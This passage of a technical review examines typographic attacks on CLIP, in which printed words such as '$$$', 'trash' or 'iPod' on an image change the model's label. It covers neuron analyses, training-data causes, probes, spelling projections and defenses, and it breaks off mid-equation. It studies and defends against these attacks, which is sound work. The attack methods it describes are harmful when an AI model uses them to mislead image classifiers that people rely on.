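Goh and colleagues used what they knew about particular neurons to choose words for their attacks. For the piggy bank, the reasoning goes like this:

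1. One neuron activates for pictures of piggy banks, and also for the written strings "price", "cheap" and "$".
2. When a picture shows a piggy bank, this neuron's activation raises the score of the label "piggy bank".
3. Its activation has the same effect on the label when writing causes it.
4. Dollar signs printed on an unrelated picture should therefore raise the score of "piggy bank", and enough of them should make it the top label.

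The dollar signs worked on more than a third of the test pictures, and the word "trash" worked on nearly all of them. "Trash" came from a neuron that responds to waste containers and to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage".

Step 3 is where the model would have to lose the difference between a thing and its name. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, wrote out how the last layer's neurons contribute to the embedding. Attention pooling has several heads, and the image embedding is

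Σₙ Σₕ (Σᵢ aₕᵢ zᵢₙ) wₙₕ,

where zᵢₙ is the activation of neuron *n* at position *i*, aₕᵢ is the weight that head *h* gives to that position, and wₙₕ is a fixed vector for that neuron and head. The sum in brackets is a single number. Activation at the position of a written note and activation at the position of an object both go into it, and nothing in the result records which was which. Other neurons may still carry the information that the picture contains writing.

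Step 3 isn't exactly true of a whole neuron, however. A neuron's effect through one head always has the same direction, but it passes through many heads, whose weights change from picture to picture. To measure how much this matters in RN50x16, a larger CLIP ResNet, Bu and Gandelsman replaced every neuron's contribution with its best single direction. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. One neuron responds to butterflies in general, but its contribution through one head is largest for clothing with butterflies on it. A word and an object could activate the same neuron and still push the embedding in somewhat different directions.

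The attack with dollar signs is good evidence for the reasoning as a whole. Someone who wanted CLIP to label a dog as a piggy bank would probably try "piggy bank" or "pig" first, and Goh and colleagues needed the recordings to think of "$$$". But they don't say how many strings chosen from the recordings failed. They also found "iPod", the word in the best-known example, by trying short category names rather than by using a neuron, as they did with "shark".

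It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on this neuron. To see which neurons matter for ImageNet, the team trained a classifier that uses only three neurons per category on average. The correct category was among its top five guesses for 56.4% of pictures. The classifier in the attack tests was far more accurate, so it must use many more neurons, and any of them might respond to dollar signs.

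The waste container neuron raises a similar doubt, because it also responds to necklaces. If "trash" worked only by activating this neuron, we might expect it to raise the score of "necklace" too. The classifier may give the neuron a larger weight for waste containers than for necklaces, or other neurons may distinguish the two.

In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that "forcing the finance neuron to fire" can make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. The surrounding text is about controlling neurons with images of text, which suggests that "forcing" means showing the model such an image rather than setting the neuron's value directly. Goh and colleagues did set values directly in a different experiment. They gave the model a blank image, raised the activation of a neuron associated with an emotion, and confirmed that the score of the matching emotion word went up. This shows that a neuron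 in this layer can raise a label's score by itself, but not that a typographic attack needs any particular neuron.

To test that, one would print the dollar signs on the pictures, hold the piggy bank neuron at zero or at its average value, and count again how many pictures the model classifies as piggy banks. If the count stayed the same, the neuron would have helped predict an effect that other neurons produce. Goh and colleagues predicted the effect successfully, but they didn't report an ablation of this kind.

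### Topic detectors or concept cells?

Calling these units "Spider-Man" or "Trump" neurons makes them sound more specific than they are. Goh and colleagues are wary of the term "concept neurons" for this reason, and prefer to think of the units as a visual version of the topic features in language models, which are active for words on related subjects. For example, a Barack Obama neuron also responds to Michelle Obama, and a neuron for mornings responds to pictures of breakfast.

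Topic detectors fit the attacks better than concept cells would. "Meow" isn't the name of a cat and dollar signs aren't the name of a piggy bank, so a neuron that responded only to a thing and its exact name wouldn't explain why these strings work. But a topic detector alone can't explain a precise label. A neuron for consumer electronics would raise the scores of many gadgets together, and something else would have to single out the iPod.

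Goh and colleagues say these associations distinguish CLIP's neurons from the hypothetical "grandmother neuron", which responds to one complex concept, such as a person's grandmother. Human neurons may have similar associations. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a report of a human neuron that responded to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and less strongly to Whoopi Goldberg. But Valdez, Papesh and colleagues say in *Distributed representation of visual objects by single neurons in the human brain* that it is unclear how single human neurons represent objects, so comparing CLIP's neurons with human ones can't settle what CLIP's neurons are.

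CLIP represents the vast majority of the people it recognises with combinations of neurons, not with a neuron for each person. Trump is the only person for whom OpenAI found a neuron in every CLIP model. There is no exact Jennifer Aniston neuron, although a neuron for the television series *Friends* responds to her. CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, but OpenAI found no San Francisco neuron and no obvious combination such as "California" plus "city".

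CLIP can represent an emotion with a combination of neurons. Goh and colleagues took phrases such as "I feel jealous", worked out which image neurons would raise each phrase's score, and reduced each result to a few neurons. "Jealous" combined the success and grumpy neurons, and "bored" combined the relaxed and grumpy neurons. If written words work in the same way, most typographic attacks depend on several neurons, and switching off one of them may have little effect.

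### Do words and pictures share a representation?

Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) argue in *Language-biased image classification* that CLIP's image encoder represents the written word "dog" differently from a picture of a dog, and that the word dominates when both are present. This seems to contradict the idea that single neurons respond to both a thing and its name.

The researchers printed 150 words in red across the middle of 274 pictures, making 41,100 combinations. Some words were broad categories such as "animal", and others were everyday words such as "dog". OpenAI's ViT-B/32 chose from a set of everyday labels. When the printed word was one of those labels, the model changed its answer for 74% of the pictures. When the printed word was a broad category, and so not among the labels, the model still changed its answer for 41%. Some of the new labels were related to the printed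 word, much as "meow" led to "Siamese cat".

People are slower to name a picture when the word printed on it is related in meaning, and psychologists generally explain this by supposing that words and pictures activate the same representations. Lemesle and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in CLIP. They used a standard measure of similarity in meaning to compare each printed word with the label CLIP had given the picture without the word. The words that changed the label were no closer in meaning to the original label than the words that didn't.

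Shared representations might not, however, produce more label changes in CLIP. The word "cat" on a picture of a dog may raise the score for "cat" and also, a little, the score for "dog". A related word could then change the label less often than an unrelated one, even if the same neurons respond to words and pictures.

In their other test, Lemesle and colleagues measured how similar the whole embeddings of 156 pictures were to one another, first without a word and then with the same word on every picture. Adding the word made all the embeddings more alike, but they still grouped by category, and "animal" and "person" had much the same effect. They expected that a shared representation would make each word affect pictures in the matching category more than the others.

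A calculation with invented numbers suggests that the expected difference could be small. Suppose two pictures have embeddings of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5, and that printing a word adds the same vector, also of length 1, to both. If the word's vector is at right angles to both pictures' embeddings, their cosine rises to (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. If the pictures show animals and the vector for "animal" has a cosine of 0.3 with each embedding, the cosine between the pictures rises to (0.5 + 0.6 + 1) / 2.6 ≈ 0.81. A difference of 0.06 would be easy to miss when comparing large tables of similarities.

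The results do count against the stronger claim that a written word and a picture of the thing it names have nearly the same embedding. Goh and colleagues' figures also count against it, since pictures of words are so similar to one another before the average is removed. Lemesle and colleagues found the same pattern in several other CLIP models, including RN50-x4, so the disagreement isn't due to a difference between networks. Some neurons in a layer can respond to both the word "spider" and pictures of spiders while many others respond only to writing or only to objects, so an embedding that combines all of them will keep words and objects partly separate.

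## Evidence from training data: why CLIP learns to read

CLIP learned to read from the same picture-caption pairs that taught it to recognise objects, although OpenAI did not train it on a reading task. To find out why, researchers have counted how often captions repeat words that appear in the picture, and have trained new models on altered data.

### Why matching captions favours reading

*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web pictures. The caption reads "Best Sheep Trainer Alive Frosted Glass Mug", and its first four words are printed on the mug.

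As an invented example, suppose a training batch contains 20 pictures of mugs. An image encoder that recognises mugs but can't read can't tell which of the 20 captions belongs to a given picture. It can give the right caption a probability of at most 5%, so the loss for that picture, the negative logarithm of the probability, is at least ln 20 ≈ 3.0. If the encoder can also read "sheep" on the mug, the probability can rise to nearly 100% and the loss can fall to nearly 0. Training adjusts the encoder to lower the loss, so it strengthens features that respond to the letters.

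Radenovic, Dubey and colleagues (2023), in *Filtering, Distillation, and Hard Negatives for Vision-Language Pre-Training*, had already warned that such pairs can teach a model to spot text instead of objects. Materzyńska and colleagues suggested that models also confuse words with things because products, signs and labels often carry the name of whatever is next to them. A tin of peas with "peas" on the label and in the caption teaches the model to connect both the tin and the letters with the same text embedding.

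CLIP's reading was good but uneven from the start. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), OpenAI's original paper on CLIP, reports these zero-shot scores:

- 90.0% on IIIT5K, a set of pictures of single words
- 88.4% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits
- 51.0% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers
- 67.9% on Rendered SST2, where the model sees a sentence from a film review as black text on white and has to decide whether it is positive or negative (guessing would give about 50%).

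Captions often repeat titles and brand names but probably seldom repeat house numbers, which may partly explain the low SVHN score.

### How often captions repeat words in the picture

Lin and colleagues ran a text-recognition program on nearly all of LAION-2B and found text in 54.6% of the pictures. A third of all pictures contained at least one word from their caption. Overall, 15.4% of caption words had an exact match in the picture, rising to 30.5% when they allowed for small spelling differences because the program misreads some letters. Both counts include common words such as "the". They also write in their introduction that more than 90% of captions share a word with the picture, which doesn't match their count of 61% among pictures with text.

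Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand according to what in the picture matched the caption.

| What matches the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Objects or scene, with no text in the picture | 46.7% |
| Objects or scene, with unrelated text in the picture | 9.8% |
| Both the objects or scene and the text | 19.1% |
| Only the text, as on many book covers | 20.7% |
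| Nothing | 3.7% |

So reading is the only way to find the right caption for a fifth of the pairs. Another fifth are like the example of the tin of peas.

OpenAI never released the data it used to train its own models, so these counts don't describe that data. LAION's makers also used an OpenAI CLIP model to choose their data, dropping image-caption pairs whose cosine similarity was below about 0.28. CC12M, a smaller collection built without CLIP, has text in 37.1% of its pictures, and only 6.2% of its caption words exactly match text in the picture. So choosing data with CLIP seems to increase the overlap, although the two collections differ in other ways.

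### How released models score pictures without their text

To test how much the text in pictures matters to a trained model, Lin and colleagues erased it from LAION pictures by filling in the area from the surrounding pixels. They then used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to measure the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each picture and its caption. As a control, they filled in areas located where text appeared in other pictures.

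The average cosine between picture and caption was 0.336 for the original pictures, which contained text. It fell to 0.297 when the text was erased, but only to 0.326 in the control. With a logit scale of 100, the difference of 0.029 between these two results would divide the odds of the right caption by about 17, if the scores of the other captions stayed the same. Erasing only the words that the caption repeats lowered the cosine to 0.299, so those words account for nearly all of the drop.

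The drop may be larger in LAION than in ordinary web data, because some LAION pictures presumably would not have passed the CLIP threshold without their text. In CC12M, erasing text lowered the average cosine by 0.011 across all pictures. If that change came entirely from the 37% of pictures with text, their cosine fell by about 0.029, compared with 0.038 in LAION before subtracting the control. LAION's selection therefore explains only part of the effect.

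This result may explain why models trained on CLIP-selected data make more errors on photographs with handwritten notes. A cosine threshold favours pairs whose caption repeats text in the image, so the next model is trained more on reading. Westerhoff and colleagues compared CommonPool models and found 79.2% object accuracy with selection by LAION's rules, which include a CLIP threshold. This was between the results for no selection and for selection by CLIP score alone. The link between text in the data and errors is still only a correlation, because the datasets also differ in what their pictures show.

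A CLIP model that reads better doesn't always make more errors when a photograph contains text. Lin and colleagues found that a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B matches pictures of single words to the typed words more closely than OpenAI's does, with an average cosine similarity of 0.368 against 0.317. Yet the LAION-2B model more often names the object in photographs with handwritten notes. Cosines from two models aren't strictly comparable, but this is the opposite of what we would expect if reading ability alone determined how often a model names the written word instead of the object.

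### Training new models on altered data

Retraining gives stronger evidence about causes, since researchers can change the data and keep the rest of the training the same. Lin and colleagues trained small CLIP models from scratch on different selections of 12 million LAION pairs. The ResNet-50 versions reached these zero-shot accuracies on ImageNet:

| Training pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 36.0% |
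| No text in the picture | 40.9% |
| Text in every picture | 12.9% |
| Text in every picture, none of it repeated in the caption | 34.9% |
| Every word of the caption appears in the picture | 1.7% |

Text in the pictures did little harm as long as the captions didn't repeat it. When the captions consisted entirely of words in the picture, the model learned almost nothing about objects. Those captions also tend to be shorter, which may be part of the reason.

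The choice of training data also changed how well the models read. In a similar experiment with 3 million CC12M pairs, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a picture of a word and the typed word was 0.220 after training only on pictures with text, 0.186 after training on a random selection, and 0.121 after training on pictures without text.

Maini and colleagues wanted to remove the pairs that teach only reading without losing useful pictures that happen to contain text. Their method, T-MARS (Text Masking and Re-Scoring), has four steps:

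1. A detection program finds the areas of text in each picture, without reading them.
2. Each area is painted over with the average colour of the pixels around it.
3. An existing CLIP model computes the cosine between the masked picture and the original caption.
4. The half of the pairs with the lowest cosines is dropped, and a new model trains on the unmasked versions of the rest.

T-MARS can keep a picture of a wine bottle with "vintage" on its label, because the bottle still matches the caption "vintage wine" once the label is blank. Among the 500 hand-sorted pairs, T-MARS removed 95 of the 103 in which only the text matched the caption. It was less accurate when both the text and the rest of the image matched, keeping 46 of those 96 pairs.

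With a pool of 64 million pairs and the same amount of training, T-MARS raised ImageNet accuracy from 26.3% to 32.5% for a ResNet-50 and from 20.4% to 25.8% for a ViT-B/32. Keeping the half of the pairs with the highest cosine similarities, but without first masking the text, gave slightly lower accuracy than using all the data. On DataComp, a benchmark for data selection, T-MARS reached 33.0% with a pool of 128 million pairs, while selecting by CLIP score reached 27.3%. The 6.5-point gain in the paper's abstract comes from combining T-MARS with a second filter.

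These gains were measured on ordinary pictures. Neither team tested how the retrained models respond to typographic attacks, and models trained on T-MARS data could still learn to read from the text that remains.

In *Less is More*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained four ViT-B/16 models for the same number of steps on different versions of a collection of 1.1 billion image-caption pairs, about 40% of which had text in the picture. To test attacks, they printed a wrong category name on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, usually the category that OpenAI's ViT-B/16 most often confused with the right one.

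| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet with wrong names |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion pairs | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| Random 0.7 billion pairs | 68.2% | 35.7% |
| All 1.1 billion pairs, with text blurred | 68.3% | 45.8% |
| The 0.7 billion pairs without text | 70.8% | 68.8% |

The model trained without text lost only two points under attack, and some of that loss may come from words covering part of the object. Training on the random selection of the same size worked no better than training on the full collection, so the smaller amount of data can't explain the improvement. A larger model, ViT-L/14, improved from 41.5% to 74.6% under attack. These results are the best evidence that text in the training pictures causes the error, although removing that text may leave a model that can't read.

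Blurring the text helped much less than removing the pictures. One possible reason is that the detection program misses some words. Blurring leaves those words in place, while removal discards the whole picture if the program finds any text in it.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of text in the pictures from that of captions repeating it. One could separate them by training a model on pictures containing text that their captions never repeat, and then attacking it. Lin and colleagues trained such models but didn't attack them.

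These results also don't show how the error arises inside the image encoder. A model trained without text might have no neurons that respond to written names, or it might have some that barely affect the embedding, and its accuracy would be the same in either case. The counts of repeated words are even weaker evidence about the mechanism because they describe the data rather than the network.

### When reading appears, and what the model learns

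Park, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, followed CLIP models through training. They made 3,000 sets, each containing a caption, a photograph-like picture of what it describes, and a picture of the caption as written text. They tested whether a model could match each picture of text to its typed caption.

Object recognition improved gradually from the beginning, but reading appeared abruptly after about 200 million training examples. The timing was about the same in runs of 256 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion examples. Across 114 published models, reading appeared at an ImageNet accuracy of around 40%. These results support the earlier guess that the ViT-B/32 models trained on only 128 million pictures resisted handwritten notes because they had never learned to read.

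By the end of training, the models picked the right typed caption for more than 70% of the pictures of text. They picked the matching photograph-like picture less than 10% of the time, or about 20% for a larger model. Materzyńska and colleagues had found a similar gap in OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which classified 56.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly with typed labels but only 10.6% when the labels were pictures of the category names. Both results are far above chance, so to the model a written word somewhat resembles the thing it names. The gap makes sense because training compares pictures only with captions, not with other pictures.

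CLIP also learned to read more than familiar words. Given a picture of a random string of letters, it picked the matching typed string out of 20,000 in 61.8% of cases, compared with 76.4% for real words.

### Is reading a shortcut?

Lin and colleagues call reading text a shortcut because it lets a model match pictures and captions without recognizing the objects. A shortcut usually means a feature that is easy to learn and works on the training data but fails on the task people care about.

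Reading doesn't seem easy for CLIP to learn, since it learns to read only after it can recognise many objects. Maini and colleagues mention that in a small experiment, a model treated printed words as noise unless some training pictures offered no other clue to the caption. But that model trained on only about 600,000 examples, so it may not have had time to learn to read at all.

Reading also doesn't seem to replace object recognition when the training data include pictures both with and without text. When Cao and colleagues removed every picture with text, ImageNet accuracy rose by just 2.1 points for ViT-B/16 and 0.3 points for ViT-L/14. The very poor object recognition in Lin and colleagues' experiments came from training on data with little to learn except reading.

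Whether reading text helps a model depends on the task. For a photograph of a bakery, the name on the sign is good evidence about the caption. Lin and colleagues tested this with BLIP, a related model that can write captions, and scored its captions by how closely they matched ones written by people. On TextCaps, where a good caption has to mention text in the picture, BLIP scored 92.1 after training on pictures with text and 41.5 after training on pictures without it. On COCO, which consists of ordinary photographs, training on pictures with text gave the lower score, but the gap was much smaller (108.9 against 116.2).

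CLIP's reading is a "shortcut" only when someone uses the model to name objects. A person who posts a photograph of an apple labelled "iPod" will probably mention the iPod in the caption, so moving the embedding towards "iPod" suits CLIP's training task of matching images with captions. The image encoder receives only the picture, with no information about whether the user wants the object or the text.

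*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that takes an instruction along with the image. Adding "Ignoring text, what is the object?" significantly raised its accuracy on ImageNet pictures with misleading words, and other instructions made the embedding represent the words instead. Some of the instructions had appeared in training, so it is less clear how well the method works with unfamiliar ones. The result suggests that a model can keep its ability to read and make fewer of these errors if it is given the question to answer.

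## Linear readouts: are the object and the word stored separately?

When a written note changes the label CLIP gives an apple, the word may have replaced the apple in the image embedding, or the embedding may contain both. Researchers have tried to find out which using linear readouts. These multiply a vector by a table of learned numbers, so they can only weight and add up what is already in the vector. If a linear readout recovers the object, the encoder has already done most of the processing needed to recognise it.

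Zero-shot classification is itself a linear readout whose weights come from the text encoder (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*). A readout with different weights can give a different answer from the same embedding.

### Spelling without meaning

Materzyńska and colleagues asked whether CLIP's reading can be separated from its recognition of objects. Their early tests with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 gave mixed results. The model matched photographs of places and of ImageNet objects with pictures of their written names well above chance. For places, it chose the right name out of 365 for 15.6% of the photographs.

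But the model could also match pictures of random letters with the typed strings. It did even better in the other direction, finding the right picture for 79.2% of typed random strings and 91.5% of real words. It had almost certainly never seen most of those random strings, so the embeddings must contain some information about spelling that doesn't depend on meaning.

### Training a projection

To test whether that information can be isolated, Materzyńska and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and learned a matrix W that multiplies its embeddings before the usual comparison. Each training example had five parts:

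- a photograph from ImageNet
- its category name, typed as "an image of a" followed by the name
- a picture of some other word or string on a white background
- the same string, typed
- the photograph again, with the string printed on it.

The strings were random letters in half of the examples and English words in the rest. The words came from a list of about 200,000, a tenth of which the team set aside for testing.

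Three pairings of these parts depend on the object. The photograph should match its category name, and so should the photograph with the string on it, which should also match the clean photograph. Three other pairings depend on the string: its picture should match the typed version, and the photograph with the string on it should match both. For each pairing, the team computed a loss like the one in CLIP's own training, which is low when the right pairs have the most similar embeddings. They then trained one matrix to "learn to spell" and another to "forget to spell":

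L_spell = L_string − L_object + γ‖I − WWᵀ‖

L_forget = L_object − L_string + γ‖I − WWᵀ‖

Here L_string and L_object are sums over the pairings. Not every pairing helped, so each final matrix uses four of the six.

The last term is the orthogonality condition. If W has k rows, it turns an embedding of 512 numbers into k numbers, each measuring how far the embedding extends along one row. The term is zero when every row has length 1 and the rows are at right angles to one another. W then preserves lengths and angles within the k-dimensional subspace spanned by its rows, and removes everything at right angles to that subspace. Without this condition, training could also stretch some directions and shrink others to fit the training examples.

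### How a projection can change the label

An invented example with two dimensions shows why this could help. The first number in an image's embedding is positive if the picture shows an apple and negative if it shows an iPod. The second is positive if the picture contains the written word "apple", negative if it contains the written word "iPod", and zero if there is no writing. Both numbers in the text embedding of the label "apple" need to be positive, because in training that caption goes with pictures of apples and pictures of the word. In this example, the text embedding of "apple" is (1, 1) and that of "iPod" is (−1, −1).

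A bare apple has the embedding (1, 0). Its dot product is 1 with the label "apple" and −1 with "iPod". Adding a prominent note that reads "iPod" changes the embedding to (1, −1.5), and the dot products become

apple: 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, iPod: −1 + 1.5 = 0.5.

The label is now "iPod", although the first number hasn't changed. A projection that keeps only the first number gives the label "apple" again, and one that keeps only the second gives the word on the note. The word determines the label in the full comparison because the comparison adds the two numbers.

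Real embeddings have no single number for spelling, but a projection can remove any set of directions, even ones that don't line up with individual numbers. Removing the spelling directions doesn't affect a direction that distinguishes objects if it is at right angles to all of them. If it is at 60 degrees to a spelling direction, removing that spelling direction leaves 87% of its length (sin 60°), and at 30 degrees, half.

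Uselis and colleagues show that, under certain training conditions, simple linear readouts can work on new combinations of familiar concepts only if the embedding is a sum of one part per concept, with the parts for different concepts varying in perpendicular directions. They found that CLIP models partly have this structure. Their argument is about concepts such as objects and their attributes, so it makes separate directions for spelling plausible but does not establish them.

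### What the two subspaces contain

The team tried sizes from 32 to 512 dimensions for the spelling matrix. With all 512, W can only rotate the space, and the model read nonsense strings about as well as before. It read them best with 64 dimensions, while 256 worked best for dropping spelling. The table gives the percentage of correct matches on held-out examples, with 1,000 category names or about 20,000 candidate strings or photographs to choose from.

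| Task | Original CLIP | Keeps spelling (64 dimensions) | Drops spelling (256 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph to its category name | 56.7 | 0.2 | 50.4 |
| Photograph with a printed string to its category name | 33.0 | 0.1 | 40.6 |
| Picture of a real word to the typed word | 76.3 | 91.9 | 1.4 |
| Picture of a nonsense string to the typed string | 61.9 | 88.2 | 0.1 |
| Photograph with a printed word to the typed word | 62.6 | 90.3 | 0.2 |
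| Photograph with a printed word to the same photograph without it | 90.0 | 1.2 | 97.8 |

Text can be read more accurately from an eighth of the dimensions than from the whole embedding, presumably because the rest mostly add differences unrelated to the string. Object recognition also doesn't seem to depend much on the dimensions used for reading. A matrix trained only to match pictures of strings with typed strings matched just 1.0% of photographs with their category names, even though its training included no penalty for recognising objects.

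Removing spelling was less selective. Printed strings lowered the original model's accuracy by 24 points and the projected model's by 10, but accuracy on clean photographs fell by 6 points, so the projection must have removed some useful visual information along with the spelling. Materzyńska and colleagues write that their method gives orthogonal subspaces, but the orthogonality condition applies only to the rows within each matrix. They trained the two matrices separately, and the losses don't require the two subspaces to be orthogonal to each other.

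Without the condition, the matrix that drops spelling classified only 12.9% of clean photographs correctly, instead of 50.4%. The spelling matrix also got worse, though less on the training task than on photographs of real words from IIIT5K. With 1,000 words to choose from, the original embedding got 69.4% right, the 64-dimensional projection 64.6%, and the same projection without the condition 44.8%. The team trained the projection on computer-rendered text, so its accuracy on real photographs suggests that the 64 dimensions represent letters and not just a few fonts.

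On the team's own photographs of objects with notes, removing spelling information with the projection raised object accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%. Azuma and Matsui later tested the published matrix and found a similar improvement on those photographs, but on their own larger set, RTA-100, accuracy rose only from 47.2% to 57.6%. On ten ordinary image collections, printing wrong names on the pictures lowered CLIP's accuracy by 27 points on average and the projected model's by 12. But the projection also lowered accuracy on the clean pictures from 61.6% to 49.5%, and on car models from 58.7% to 40.3%. The team had trained the matrix on ImageNet's categories, which don't require telling one car model from another, so the training did little to preserve the directions that distinguish them.

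### Pictures made from each subspace

Materzyńska and colleagues also used the projections to generate pictures. The program they used starts from a random picture code and adjusts it to raise the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and a typed prompt. With ordinary CLIP, a prompt such as "peas" can produce both peas and the letters of the word. For each projection, the program compared the projected embeddings instead.

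The team made 1,000 pictures from real words and 1,000 from nonsense strings, and ran a text-recognition program on them. A picture counted as containing text if the detected word covered more than 10% of its area and shared at least two letters with the prompt. The share of pictures containing text was 25.4% higher with the spelling projection than with the original CLIP model, and 54.9% higher than with the projection without spelling. The team reports that the share for the projection without spelling was close to zero, so if the differences are percentage points, text appeared in about 55% of pictures with the spelling projection and 30% with the original model.

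Two matching letters is a lenient standard, but the rate was near zero. The program could add letters if they raised the score, so without the spelling directions they evidently didn't raise it. Some pictures still had a texture that looked like writing, though less like the Latin alphabet. So the projection seems to remove the identity of the letters more thoroughly than the general look of text.

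### Separating them without training

In *CLIP in Mirror*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) separated information about the object from information about the word without any training, by comparing a picture with its mirror image. Mirroring leaves a dog recognizable but usually makes a word unreadable. Across ten image collections, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a picture and its mirror image was 0.985. It fell to 0.823 when each picture had a word printed on it.

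Wang and colleagues marked every position in the embedding whose sign changed when the picture was flipped. For pictures with text, this was about a quarter of the positions. On photographs with notes, those positions alone let CLIP name the written word 61.0% of the time, against 36.4% for the whole embedding. The remaining positions gave the right word 23.2% of the time, so information about the word is concentrated in some positions but not confined to them. A more refined formula, which also uses the difference between the original and flipped pictures' embeddings, raised word recognition to 72.5%. Wang and colleagues say they can't fully separate text from objects because the two are so deeply entangled.

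### Following the object and the word through the layers

The projections work on the finished embedding. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) compared their object and word probes at every layer of five OpenCLIP vision transformers, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG, to see when each kind of information appears. They reported the comparison in *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*, an earlier version of *Dyslexify*. The pictures came from 100 ImageNet categories, and each had a random wrong category name printed on it.

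In all five models, the word probe was more than 99% accurate at the last layer. Its accuracy was low in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. The object probe improved gradually across layers. Since both probes use only the class token, the sharp rise shows when information about the word reaches that token. The patch tokens might contain it much earlier.

Hufe and colleagues also compared the probes before and after each step within a layer. Attention steps consistently raised accuracy, which makes sense because only attention can bring in information from the patches. MLP steps tended to lower it. To check whether the MLPs compress the class token, the team counted how many principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most, they needed to account for 95% of the variance. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along those directions, from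 largest to smallest, the count is the smallest k for which

(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d) ≥ 0.95,

where d is the length of the vector. In ViT-B, this count mostly rose after attention and fell after MLPs, most clearly in layers 3 to 7. The pattern broke down later on. The MLPs in layers 9 and 11 raised the count, and the attention step in layer 11 lowered it sharply.

Hufe and colleagues suggest that the MLPs compress or discard information. A lower count doesn't prove this, because an MLP that adds a lot of variance along a few directions will lower the count even if everything else stays in place. The MLPs don't permanently remove the word, since the probe recovers it almost perfectly at the end.

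### Is the object lost or outweighed?

If the final vector contains both the object and the word, the error may come from how the zero-shot comparison weighs them. The object probes fit this explanation. Their accuracy keeps rising through the network, including in the layers where information about the word enters, but it should fall there if the word overwrote the object. In zero-shot classification of the same kind of pictures, the five models classified the object correctly in only 47% to 62% of them, compared with 74% to 85% without the printed words.

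Hufe and colleagues show the object probe's accuracy only as a curve, and the lack of a number for the last layer weakens the comparison. The probe also has an advantage over zero-shot classification because all its training pictures had misleading words on them, so it could learn to give the word's directions no weight. Writing can still mislead a readout that has learned to use it as evidence. The printed word "trash" fooled Goh and colleagues' linear probes, so the weakness isn't limited to comparisons with text embeddings.

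Azuma and Matsui provide more direct evidence that the image embedding still contains information about the object. Their method, Defense-Prefix, leaves the image embedding unchanged and inserts one learned vector, like an extra word, before the class name in every label. They trained the vector to reduce the effect of printed words while otherwise keeping the results the same. On three sets of photographs with notes, average object accuracy rose from 46.8% to 64.5%, while average accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than one point. As with the better-worded labels for the apple, the embeddings of the photographs that were newly classified correctly must already have contained information about the object. For the photographs that were still misclassified, that information might be missing, or one extra vector might not be enough to recover it.

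CLIP has a similar problem with colours. Shown an orange square and a blue triangle, it often can't tell the right caption from one with the colours swapped. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) found that it chose the right caption for pictures of simple shapes 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet linear probes on the same image embeddings identified which of eight colours a given shape had with 96% accuracy. Applying a linear map to the text embeddings made the captions easier to tell apart. These results show that zero-shot errors are poor evidence that information is missing from an image embedding, though they don't explain typographic attacks.

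### Information that is present and information that is used

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a probe may find information the model doesn't use, because a vector can contain leftovers from earlier processing. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found something similar in language models, where probes reliably recovered a linguistic property even when the models couldn't use it for their task. So even if a probe can identify the written word halfway through CLIP, that doesn't show that later layers use this information to produce the predicted label.

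The last step is simpler because the label depends only on the final embedding and the text embeddings. When Materzyńska and colleagues removed the spelling directions, many labels changed back to the object. Because this was an intervention and not just a readout, it shows that the zero-shot comparison depended on information in those directions. It doesn't show which parts of the encoder put the information there.

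High probe accuracy also needs a baseline for comparison, because studies reviewed by Belinkov (2021) in *Probing Classifiers* found that probes could recover a good deal even from random features. The word probes' low accuracy in early layers provides a partial baseline. But Hufe and colleagues' probes had to distinguish only 100 names, printed in three fonts, so they could have succeeded by learning what each printed name looks like, which wouldn't show that the model connects the name with a meaning.

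Hufe and colleagues found a clear case of this when they trained another linear classifier to tell pictures with added words from the originals. It separated the two sets perfectly, but it classified many originals with real writing in them as having no text, because it had learned what the added words looked like rather than whether a picture contained writing.

A stricter test is to change the look of the text between training and testing. Vennam, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Text Semantics in CLIP Image Encoders*, rendered film reviews as pictures and trained a linear probe on one font at a time to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, for which guessing gives about 0.5. For one CLIP model, a probe trained on a plain font scored 0.78 on that font, 0.77 on Times New Roman and 0.69 on a font that imitates handwriting. When they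 scrambled the letters or replaced each with the one nine places later in the alphabet, the scores fell to about 0.6 on the same text style and close to 0.5 on others. The probes must therefore have used more than the shapes of the letters. One could check the layer-by-layer word probes in the same way, by training them on printed names and testing them on photographs of handwritten notes.

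## Splitting the image representation into attention heads labelled with text

Linear probes and projections don't show which parts of the image encoder add the written word to the embedding. Gandelsman and colleagues split a vision transformer's image embedding into one contribution per attention head and described each in text. For one head in ViT-L/14, the top five descriptions are all about letters.

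### Writing the embedding as a sum

Every step in a vision transformer only adds to the class token, so the image embedding *M* is

M = P·z₀ + Σₗ P·aₗ + Σₗ P·mₗ.

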